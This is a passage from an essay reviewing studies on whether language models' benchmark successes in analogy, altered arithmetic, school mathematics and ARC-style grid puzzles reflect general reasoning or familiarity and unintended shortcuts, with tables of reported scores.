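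Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that don't transfer and partly on more general ability. I think their numbers support both conclusions. A solver that couldn't add in base 9 would almost never be right by luck, but GPT-4 was right 39% of the time. With sixteen worked examples, its accuracy rose to 88%, which is hard to explain if it had only a base-10 procedure. The models that did best on the familiar tasks also tended to do best on the altered ones.

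The study has no human comparison. Its authors supposed that people might do worse on the variants when rushed but would manage them with enough time. This is plausible for base 9 but less obvious for some other tasks, such as placing chords on a guitar with unusual tuning.

### GPT-3 against undergraduates

The letter-string dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 scored higher than the average student. The problems used six kinds of change, including extending a sequence, replacing its last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Harder problems also altered the string to be changed, for example by doubling every letter or reversing the order.

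GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles that the researchers invented for the study, though the best student got every one right. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had learned to reason by analogy without any training on these tasks.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. They scrambled the alphabet and had letters move two places instead of one. In the eight-letter alphabet above, h d m would change to h d f, and b f g to b f c. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of problem. It held up on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, which require no letter that isn't already in the string. The accuracy of 121 students stayed roughly level.

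This seriously weakened the original claim. GPT-3 had outscored students on the published problems but failed most of the altered ones, while the changes hardly affected students' performance.

### The dispute over counting

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet makes the solver convert letters into positions. In the eight-letter example, h d m (1 2 3) changes to h d b (1 2 4), so b f g (4 5 6) should change to 4 5 7. Language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list, so their failures might reflect poor counting and be little evidence about their ability to reason by analogy.

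To test this, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often wrote code to look up each letter's position, though nobody had told it to count. It did about as well as people on Hodel and West's alphabet, for both one-place and two-place steps. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. In an earlier experiment by Lewis and Mitchell, 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, like the answer b f b above.

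Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning rather than from the ability to count. This matters less for the wider argument, because either way GPT-4 had an ability that the answer-only test missed.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. A solver can find the letter after g in the invented alphabet by looking at the letter to its right, without knowing that g is sixth. They thought turning the puzzle into arithmetic missed its point, which was to study general ideas such as "next" and "previous".

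Their experiments back this up fairly well. They scrambled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols, and tested 263 people along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet every time, and the previous one at least 97% of the time, without running code. On the simplest kind of analogy, people averaged 75% over all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People's accuracy was about the same in every alphabet, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols. (GPT-3 is a better case for the reply. When letters had moved, it named the next one only 82% of the time, so some of its failures could be simple lookup errors.)

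Their result on digit matrices is harder still to explain by counting. A simple matrix has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank, and the solver fills the blank with 6. The original problems always put the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell:

| | Original matrices | Blank moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
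| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored almost ten points above people on the original task and 29 below them on the altered one, so its score fell 39 points more than theirs. The task involves no alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's score (last column), so its performance did not depend on every familiar feature of the format.

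They found something similar with stories. GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. Eighteen problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much confidence.

So Lewis and Mitchell can still claim that the GPT models' analogical ability was less robust than people's, at least when the models had to answer at once, but not that the models lacked the ability altogether, which they don't claim. They also did not test reasoning models or let the GPT models think in writing, because both sides regarded a simple prompt without examples as the most interesting case. I find this less convincing than they do, because a test can leave out worked examples and still allow time to think. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 letter-string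 problems and could think as they liked before answering.

### School mathematics with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses that add steps to the calculation, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but should not change the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

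The study covered 25 models, among them two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
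| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the drops as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Some columns support this much more strongly than others.

The drop in scores when names and numbers were changed was the most widely discussed, but it is the weakest evidence. It was small for the stronger models, and o1-mini improved. The original scores come from only 100 questions, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points amounts to about three questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues first found the drops statistically significant for most models. They later acknowledged that the results would not be significant under the assumptions of their critics, who favoured a different test.

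*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined 20 models with a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. It found a significant drop in scores for only eight. The new versions of the questions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop for several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed this explanation because two of their models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Among the models that still showed a drop, the re-examination found a mix of causes, including weak arithmetic and mismatching quantities and names. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

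Extra clauses that add to the calculation make a problem harder for anyone, so the scores in that column are weak evidence about the effect of familiarity. They do show a large difference between models, since Phi-3-mini lost more than half its accuracy and o1-preview lost almost none.

The test with an irrelevant clause provides the study's strongest evidence, since even o1-preview lost about 15 points. In one example, it reduced today's prices by 10% because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year. This looks like a stored habit of turning every number into an operation. Some of the questions are odd, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might well take it into account, reasonably assuming that the writer mentioned it for a reason.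 The researchers didn't give the questions to people, so we don't know how many would do this.

### Reasoning models and noisy matrices

These findings would be mostly of historical interest if reasoning models coped with altered tasks as well as people do, but the evidence for that is patchy. The most striking result comes from *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 on Raven-style matrices that describe each figure in text, as a list of values for its size, colour and so on. The tests began with I-RAVEN, which fixes a flaw in the answer choices of an older set. A harder version, I-RAVEN-X, has longer rows and a much wider range of values.

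They then added two kinds of noise. They gave some attributes random values unrelated to the answer, and made the remaining values uncertain by spreading some probability over neighbouring values. This imitates a solver that can't see the figures clearly.

The accuracy of o3-mini fell from 86.6% on I-RAVEN to 17.0% on the noisy version of I-RAVEN-X, and R1's fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. Random guessing among the eight answers would score 12.5%. On the harder version, o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning, so the drop was not simply a result of stopping early. A program designed for this kind of matrix fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%, so the noisy puzzles still contained enough information to solve most of them.

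The 70-point drop cannot all be attributed to dependence on familiar puzzles. In later work on the benchmark, the group found that reasoning models handled longer rows and wider ranges better than ordinary language models did, but still had serious trouble with uncertainty. Uncertainty changes the reasoning as well as the setting, because the solver has to weigh several possible values for each attribute and work out which rule is most probable overall. The specialized program was built to do this. There is also no human score for comparison, and I suspect most people would do badly if given long rows of probabilities in text.

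The result therefore shows a real weakness in two reasoning models from early 2025, but it gives much less support to the claim that they solved the original matrices by retrieving templates.

### Repeats of the older tests

The best new evidence from school mathematics concerns irrelevant clauses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt this test with controls the original lacked. Besides misleading clauses, the researchers added harmless filler, with or without a number. Misleading clauses lowered scores by roughly ten points whether the model reasoned step by step or answered directly. Filler with a number lowered them by about five points with step-by-step reasoning and seven with direct answers. Filler without a number made no detectable difference, so extra length does not explain the drops.

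So this drop remained in 2026, and roughly half to two-thirds of it may come from the mere presence of a stray number. The study relies on editing models' internal activity, which outsiders can only do with open models, so it doesn't measure how much an irrelevant clause would lower the scores of GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

Models still struggled with other altered problems in *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which automatically rewrote questions from a benchmark of causal reasoning. The hardest rewrites added a counterfactual assumption to the question, and even the best model in each family lost about 20% of its accuracy on them. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy less. Here too, the counterfactual version requires more reasoning than the original, so part of the drop would probably occur in people.

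Researchers still use arithmetic in unusual number bases, too. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt of Wu and colleagues and shows some responses to the problem 66 + 50 in base 7. One response gives 116, the base-10 sum. Others reach the correct answer, 146. Some of their reasoning carries at seven directly, and some converts the numbers to base 10 (48 and 35), adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to base 7.

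Converting is slower, but it works in any base. A defender of the template argument could call "convert, add, convert back" one more template, and that may be right, but it is far more general than a table of base-10 sums, and a solver that uses it doesn't need a familiar base. A few printed answers can't show how often models succeed. A model that can solve an open problem in mathematics, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can presumably add in base 9, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of all 11 tasks on the leading models of 2026.

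The gap is widest for letter strings, the most disputed task. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues that hints at progress since GPT-4. Claude 3 matched people on analogies that involved the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. However, this was a different test, and none of the three was a reasoning model.

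Newer work on letter strings has mostly turned to how models solve the problems. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on analogies in the ordinary alphabet. With two examples, the models could mostly replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, but they found it harder to replace the first letter with the previous one. On the second task, one Gemma model produced the correct new letter only 24% of the time, yet copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time. It had apparently picked up which letters to leave alone but failed to step backwards through the alphabet. This gives Webb and colleagues some support, because it shows how a model can fail an analogy at one small operation. Going backwards is also less familiar than going forwards, even in the ordinary alphabet.

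Changing the names and numbers in a problem now lowers many models' scores little or not at all, and part of the drop reported earlier was probably never real. Early reasoning models also handled extra steps much better. Irrelevant clauses and noisy values still clearly lowered the scores of the models that researchers tested. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests with invented alphabets, moved blanks or base-9 addition on the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. I suspect most of those drops would be small today, since the tasks are short and the models can check each step in writing, and testing this would take little effort.

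### What a drop can show

When a change to a task, such as moving the blank in a digit matrix, lowers a model's accuracy but not people's, the model's success must have depended on something about the familiar version. Such a drop is evidence against general intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a system that needs new practice for every small change is not acquiring skills efficiently.

A drop in performance on an altered task does not by itself show that the model lacks the underlying competence. GPT-4 did poorly at base-9 addition until it saw worked examples, and at problems with scrambled alphabets until it could write out its reasoning and run code. Judging competence therefore requires further tests under better conditions.

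Even dependence on familiarity is hard to establish if the variant is inherently harder. Wu and colleagues admit that base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums, and that a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Researchers can use human data to correct for this, but human studies don't always agree. Hodel and West found that students did about equally well on all their versions, but Webb and colleagues, using the same scrambled alphabet, found that people had clearly more trouble with two-place steps than with one-place steps.

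Human performance is also a poor baseline when people do badly on the task too. On Lewis and Mitchell's most complex letter-string problems, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%. Both scores were too low to drop much, so their stability between alphabets isn't evidence of robustness.

Limits on output length are a bigger problem with reasoning models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven open models on logic puzzles and counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space. Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran out even on moderately sized puzzles. An unfamiliar variant usually makes a model write more, so a fixed limit can make a longer solution look like a failure. Researchers can check for this by reporting unfinished answers separately, or by raising the limit and seeing whether the drop in scores shrinks.

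Unclear instructions can have the same effect, and comprehension checks only partly guard against them. A model may know what follows 8 in base 9 and still write its final answer in base 10. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) addresses this with a base-7 prompt that spells out the carrying rule and the form of the answer. A model asked for 5 + 6 has therefore been told to write 14, and the paper counts 11 as wrong. Without such instructions, marking 11 wrong would not distinguish bad addition from a misunderstanding about notation.

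The opposite error is also possible and will probably become more common, because published variants can enter the training data of later models. Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet has been public since 2023, and Webb and colleagues used it again. If a 2026 model solved every problem in that alphabet, it might have become more flexible or it might have seen the alphabet before. The best replication would generate new alphabets on the day of the test, give them to people as well, and let the models reason for as long as they need.

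## Inspecting solutions for unintended rules and format regularities

A solver can also get an unaltered puzzle right for a reason its designer didn't intend. In the yellow-bar puzzle, "keep the highest shape" fit the demonstrations just as well as the intended rule, "keep the largest shape". Researchers look for such cases by checking whether a test's construction reveals the answers, and by asking solvers to state the rules they used.

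### Answers without the puzzle

The clearest case of a puzzle's format giving away the answer is in RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, released in 2019. Each puzzle has eight possible answers, and the program made each wrong one by changing a single attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or colour.

Suppose the right answer is a large grey triangle. The eight choices might then be:

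- a large grey triangle
- a large grey square, a large grey circle and a large grey pentagon
- a small grey triangle and a medium grey triangle
- a large black triangle and a large white triangle

Six of the eight answer choices are large, six are grey and five are triangles. Only one choice has all three of these common features, so a solver can pick it without looking at the matrix.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, found that neural networks could learn to do this. Networks that saw only the answer choices still chose correctly far more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. They then made a corrected version of RAVEN, called I-RAVEN, on which o3-mini later scored 86.6%. In a simple case, their method picks one wrong value for each of three attributes, say square, small and black, and offers all eight combinations of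 right and wrong values. Each value appears four times, so counting doesn't help, and networks that saw only the choices did little better than guessing. Some networks that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on I-RAVEN even when they saw the whole puzzle, so the flaw had probably inflated their RAVEN scores.

ARC-AGI can't have this particular flaw, because it offers no answer choices, but its demonstration pairs can still contain accidental patterns.

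### The rules behind correct grids

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind each answer as well as produce the output grid. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, also took part in the letter-string dispute. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. It has 30 test grids per concept, or 480 tasks in total, all meant to be easy for people.

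The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. They had one attempt at each task and received the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could write and execute Python code. The human answers came from online participants in the original 2023 study, who saw images, drew their grids in an editor and described their rules.

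The team then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules and wrong ones, which didn't fit the demonstrations. One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed it. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time.

With text input and Python, the results were as follows. The last four columns divide up the correct grids only.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
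|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers by o3 and Gemini relied on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure rises to about 9% when we exclude the rules that the team could not classify, which were nearly a fifth of the human rules.

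o3 did slightly better than people when only the output grids were scored. If a task counts as solved only when the grid is correct and the rule is an intended one, o3 solved 55% of the tasks. People solved at least 54%, and about 67% if their unclear rules were intended ones as often as the rest. o3's lead therefore disappears and probably becomes a deficit.

### Sorting shapes by colour code

In one task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two.

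Both rules fit this simplified example. Suppose a grid contains three shapes of equal size, which are blue, yellow and red from top to bottom. The standard text format writes blue as 1, red as 2 and yellow as 4. The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, which leaves yellow. Gemini's rule sorts the shapes by color code and removes the first two, which also leaves yellow. If the order from top to bottom were yellow, blue, red, the intended rule would leave blue, but Gemini's would still leave yellow.

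The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, and nobody looking at the coloured shapes would think that red comes before yellow. In the real task, Gemini's rule fit every demonstration but gave the wrong grid on the test.

Other unintended rules also gave the right grid. In a task that asks for the colour in the middle of a row, Claude looked for the values that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. In another task, which asks for the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains all its cells. A partly covered shape usually has cells missing, so this rule works on the demonstrations and all the test grids. It would fail if the shape on top were a thin cross, which fills little of its own box.

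Some of the labels are debatable. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether cells touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this rule as a stand-in for containment, but a mathematician would define "outside" in much the same way, as having a path to the edge, and the rule works for closed containers of any shape.

The team also counted words and found that people's rules more often mentioned things such as shapes, squares and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This fits the general finding, but the models received rows of digits and the people saw pictures, so some of the difference probably comes from the input.

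### How often an unintended rule works

A defender of the models can reply that any rule that fits all the demonstrations is a legitimate solution. Beger and colleagues partly agree, and don't call unintended rules incorrect. Even human experts can disagree about what a task's rule is. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 task with three-by-three grids, in which each row has one grey cell whose position determines the row's colour. Two programmers independently wrote code to generate more examples. One kept the three-by-three format, while the other allowed wider grids, split each row into three regions and coloured the row according to which region contained the grey cell. Both versions fit the original demonstrations.

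Still, a solver needs a rule that works on the next case, and unintended rules are much less reliable at this. The published percentages for text input with Python imply the following numbers of correct grids:

| | With an intended rule | With an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

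(Claude's figures are lower partly because it sometimes laid out a correct grid in a format that the scoring rejected.)

When o3 used an unintended rule, it got the grid wrong almost half the time. This supports the skeptics' view that such rules are worse. The ordinary score therefore already penalizes them to some extent, and more test grids per task would penalize them further. If a rule works on 55% of grids and the grids are independent, it gets through three grids 17% of the time and ten grids 0.3% of the time. Real grids from the same task aren't independent, as Claude's bounding-box rule shows, but more grids would still catch more unintended rules.

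The same numbers limit how far this argument can explain scores near the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, its unintended rules fail 45% of the time, as o3's did, and they cause all its errors. Then it used them on only about 3% of the tasks, or about 7% if it had the two attempts the official rules allow and each failed independently. This estimate is crude, since it applies one model's failure rate on ConceptARC to other models on a different test. A model that had learned how ARC-AGI's designers tend to build tasks might find unintended rules that hardly ever fail on them. But a model that regularly sorted shapes by colour code could not score 98.5% unless that rule happened to give the right answers on the test tasks.

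There is also some evidence that o3 was often able to find the intended rule even when it settled on another one. In the run above, it stated an intended rule on 57% of tasks. The team classified its rules in four runs with text input, at low and medium reasoning effort, with and without Python. For 86% of tasks, o3 stated an intended rule in at least one of these four runs.

More reasoning didn't reliably lead o3 to the intended rules. Without Python, o3 stated 257 intended rules at low effort and 262 at medium effort, while the number of unintended rules rose from 99 to 136. It mostly seems to have used the extra reasoning to find some rule that fit, whether or not it was the intended one. With Python, however, the number of intended rules rose from 230 to 275 and the number of unintended ones hardly changed, so we can't tell from a single pair of runs whether more reasoning favors intended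 rules.

### Images instead of digits

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received images. Without Python, all three solved between 4% and 6% of the tasks. With Python, o3 solved 29.2%, largely because it could use image-processing software to read the grid, but Claude solved 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%.

With image input, the models were much better at stating rules than at producing grids. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks, Gemini on 23.5% and Claude on 14.4%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused a colour. The team found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Gemini's image scores alone would suggest that it understood almost none of these tasks. Scores therefore understate the models' understanding when the input is an image, though they overstate it when the input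 is text.

The image results also suggest that input format doesn't fully explain the difference between people and the models. In the main comparison, people saw pictures and the models saw digits, and a person given digits might also notice that one number was larger than another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. But if the digits were the whole explanation, o3's unintended rules should have become rare with images. Instead, they accounted for 19% of its correct grids with images, compared with 21% with text. Wrong rules accounted for another 11% of the correct grids with images. The comparison is imperfect because o3 solved only 140 tasks from images and could use Python to turn a picture back into numbers.

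Beger and colleagues answer the objection differently, noting that companies and the ARC Prize Foundation report scores from models given digits, and that people treat those scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction. If digits allow shortcuts that pictures don't, the scores are weaker evidence, whatever people would do with the same input.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

The team also tested whether ARC-AGI scores depend on the digits. They took the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The puzzles were otherwise the same. They ran GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort, twice on each version:

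| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

A solver that treated the digits as arbitrary names for colours should do about as well with other names. With other names, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, much more than its scores varied between runs with digits. Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the standard encoding through training on ARC tasks, and may also be using numerical shortcuts like those in ConceptARC.

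That is a reasonable reading of what they call a preliminary study, but another is that long rows of punctuation might be harder for a language model to process, even one that had never encountered an ARC task. Developers of ARC systems think that notation matters. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver whose developers compared nine ways of writing a grid, one of them with symbols, before choosing comma-separated digits. However, GPT-4 did about equally well on Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices, though these had only nine cells, when symbols replaced the digits.

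A cleaner test would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. The grids would look just as ordinary, but a memorized colour code would be useless and rules based on numerical order would often fail.

GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score with an encoding it had probably seldom seen for such puzzles. Most of its performance on these tasks therefore did not depend on the digits. The test used public tasks, which are the most likely to appear in training data, so the drop might be smaller on the semi-private set.

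### Overfitting when the test is secret

ARC Prize makes a broader argument about familiarity with the format. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does well on them and badly on new ones. Testing on secret tasks is the standard way to catch this.

That check is weaker if a model has trained on millions of invented puzzles like the secret ones. Reasoning models weaken it further, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, because they can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from their training data. The invented puzzles therefore only have to be similar enough to the secret ones for the model to adapt. Such a model will do well on both the public and secret tasks, and its weakness will show only on a different kind of task.

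ARC Prize's published evidence that models are familiar with its benchmark is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. ARC Prize believes this familiarity is helping models solve the tasks, but was "not precisely sure how much" and could not tell whether companies had trained for the benchmark on purpose. *ARC Prize 2025* likewise could not quantify the effect.

Public programs, papers and discussions have used the same colour code for years, so a model could have learned it without training on any invented puzzles. A model that knows the code might still have to work out each rule from scratch.

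Calling this overfitting is also open to dispute. A person who practised on thousands of grid puzzles would get better at new ones, and most people would say they had learned something. In Chollet's terms, though, that practice counts as experience, so the same score would indicate less intelligence than it would in a beginner. ARC Prize's argument is strong in this sense, even if the models can do everything their scores suggest within the grid format.

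Measuring the effect would require new tasks of the same difficulty from designers with different habits. Beger and colleagues did something similar in the PotARCin study, using 50 handmade puzzles that no model had seen. Five models from 2026 generally produced fewer correct grids on these than on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. But the team thinks the new puzzles are somewhat harder, and it checked only informally that people could solve them, so the drop could come from difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The ARC Prize Foundation dealt with the problem in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games different in kind from the public ones.

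### Whether the stated rules are the real ones

The ConceptARC results assume that the models used the rules they stated, which they may not have. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments that test whether a model's stated reasoning matters to its answers. In one, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. In another, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Mitchell herself told the magazine that the text a reasoning model writes doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside it.

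In the ConceptARC study, the models stated their rules in their final answers, not in the reasoning that came before, and the team checked these rules against the grids the models produced. With text input, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but it is not conclusive, because a model could find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to match.

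o3's incorrect grids are more convincing evidence that the unintended rules it stated often guided its answers. In 61 cases, it stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations and then got the test grid wrong. If it had been using the intended concept and only describing it badly, it should usually have got these grids right, as it did 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule.

The labels for individual tasks are less reliable, so they can't firmly establish that o3 solves a particular task by a particular shortcut. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, and the rule was put in the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation may come from the classifiers, who didn't always agree. The overall proportions hardly changed between runs, so the finding that o3 often uses unintended rules is fairly secure.

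### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated this hand classification on models from 2026. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Two later studies are relevant to this question.

The main PotARCin experiment tested whether a model that solves a task can use the rule in other ways. Beger and colleagues took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models to do five more things with each rule:

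- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five new examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models produced the correct output grid on 63% to 89% of the tasks, but did all five other things correctly on only 21% to 58% of them. In one case, GPT-5.4 solved the ordinary task but failed all five of the others.

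Much of that drop follows from requiring five correct answers at once. A model that got each of the five questions right 88% of the time, independently, would get all five right on only 53% of the tasks. The researchers tried to separate this effect from a real lack of understanding, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had initially passed everything. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when asked five different questions about a rule, and 20.2% of the time when asked the same kind of question five times. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the failures look like general unreliability.

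Another of their results suggests that unintended rules cause only a minority of these errors. A model that had settled on an unintended rule would write a program for that rule, and its other answers would agree with the program even when they were officially wrong. The researchers looked at wrong answers in cases where the model's program had passed the task's own demonstrations and test. Only 21% of those answers agreed with the program. The rest contradicted it, which looks more like carelessness than like steady use of a different rule. (Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and they answered each question in a separate conversation, without seeing their own program.)

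The models were much worse at rejecting people's mistakes. On the 50 new tasks, they accepted 47% to 71% of the faulty examples that came from human errors or from the puzzles' creators. Many of these examples follow a plausible misreading of the rule. A few may be valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations, so accepting a faulty example does not always mean that a model misunderstood the task.

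Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested how consistently eight open models solve different test grids from the same task. They wrote a program that generates new tasks about the 16 ConceptARC concepts, reviewed 1,600 of them by hand, and gave each one three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

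One would expect this if the model often relied on rules that fit the demonstrations but failed on some of the test grids, or if it made frequent slips. Even a solver that understood every rule would get all ten grids right on only 60% of the tasks if it made a mistake on one grid in 20. The study didn't collect the models' rules, so its results don't show how much each problem contributed. A side experiment gives some support to the first explanation. A small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids on 2% of the tasks when it had three examples per task, and on 58% when it had 24. Each extra example can eliminate some unintended rules, although more training data would help the network in other ways too.

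Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence in a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read each task's demonstrations, and measured how similarly it represented different tasks. They compared each task with one that required the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, and with one that required a different action. In the network's middle layers, the representation of the task with the same action was closer 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure was still about 72%, so visual similarity explains little of the effect.

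Qwen3.5-27B therefore seems to represent the action a task requires in a way that carries over between quite different scenes. Puzzle-specific shortcuts would not obviously produce this. Grouping by action was stronger than grouping by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as inside and outside, at 73% against 65%. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's representation towards another group and checking whether the model then performs that group's action.

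## Cost records: how much of a score search can buy

A solver that finds the intended rule only after trying thousands of others may deserve little credit for it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a skeptic can argue that a score reached this way reflects the budget more than the solver's intelligence. This argument is easier to check than the other three because ARC Prize has published costs alongside scores since December 2024.

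### One right answer in a thousand tries

Suppose a solver has a chance *p* of producing the right candidate on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 1,000, at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 8,000 tries succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A solver that fails on 999 of every 1,000 tries can therefore look almost perfect on a test that counts only final answers.

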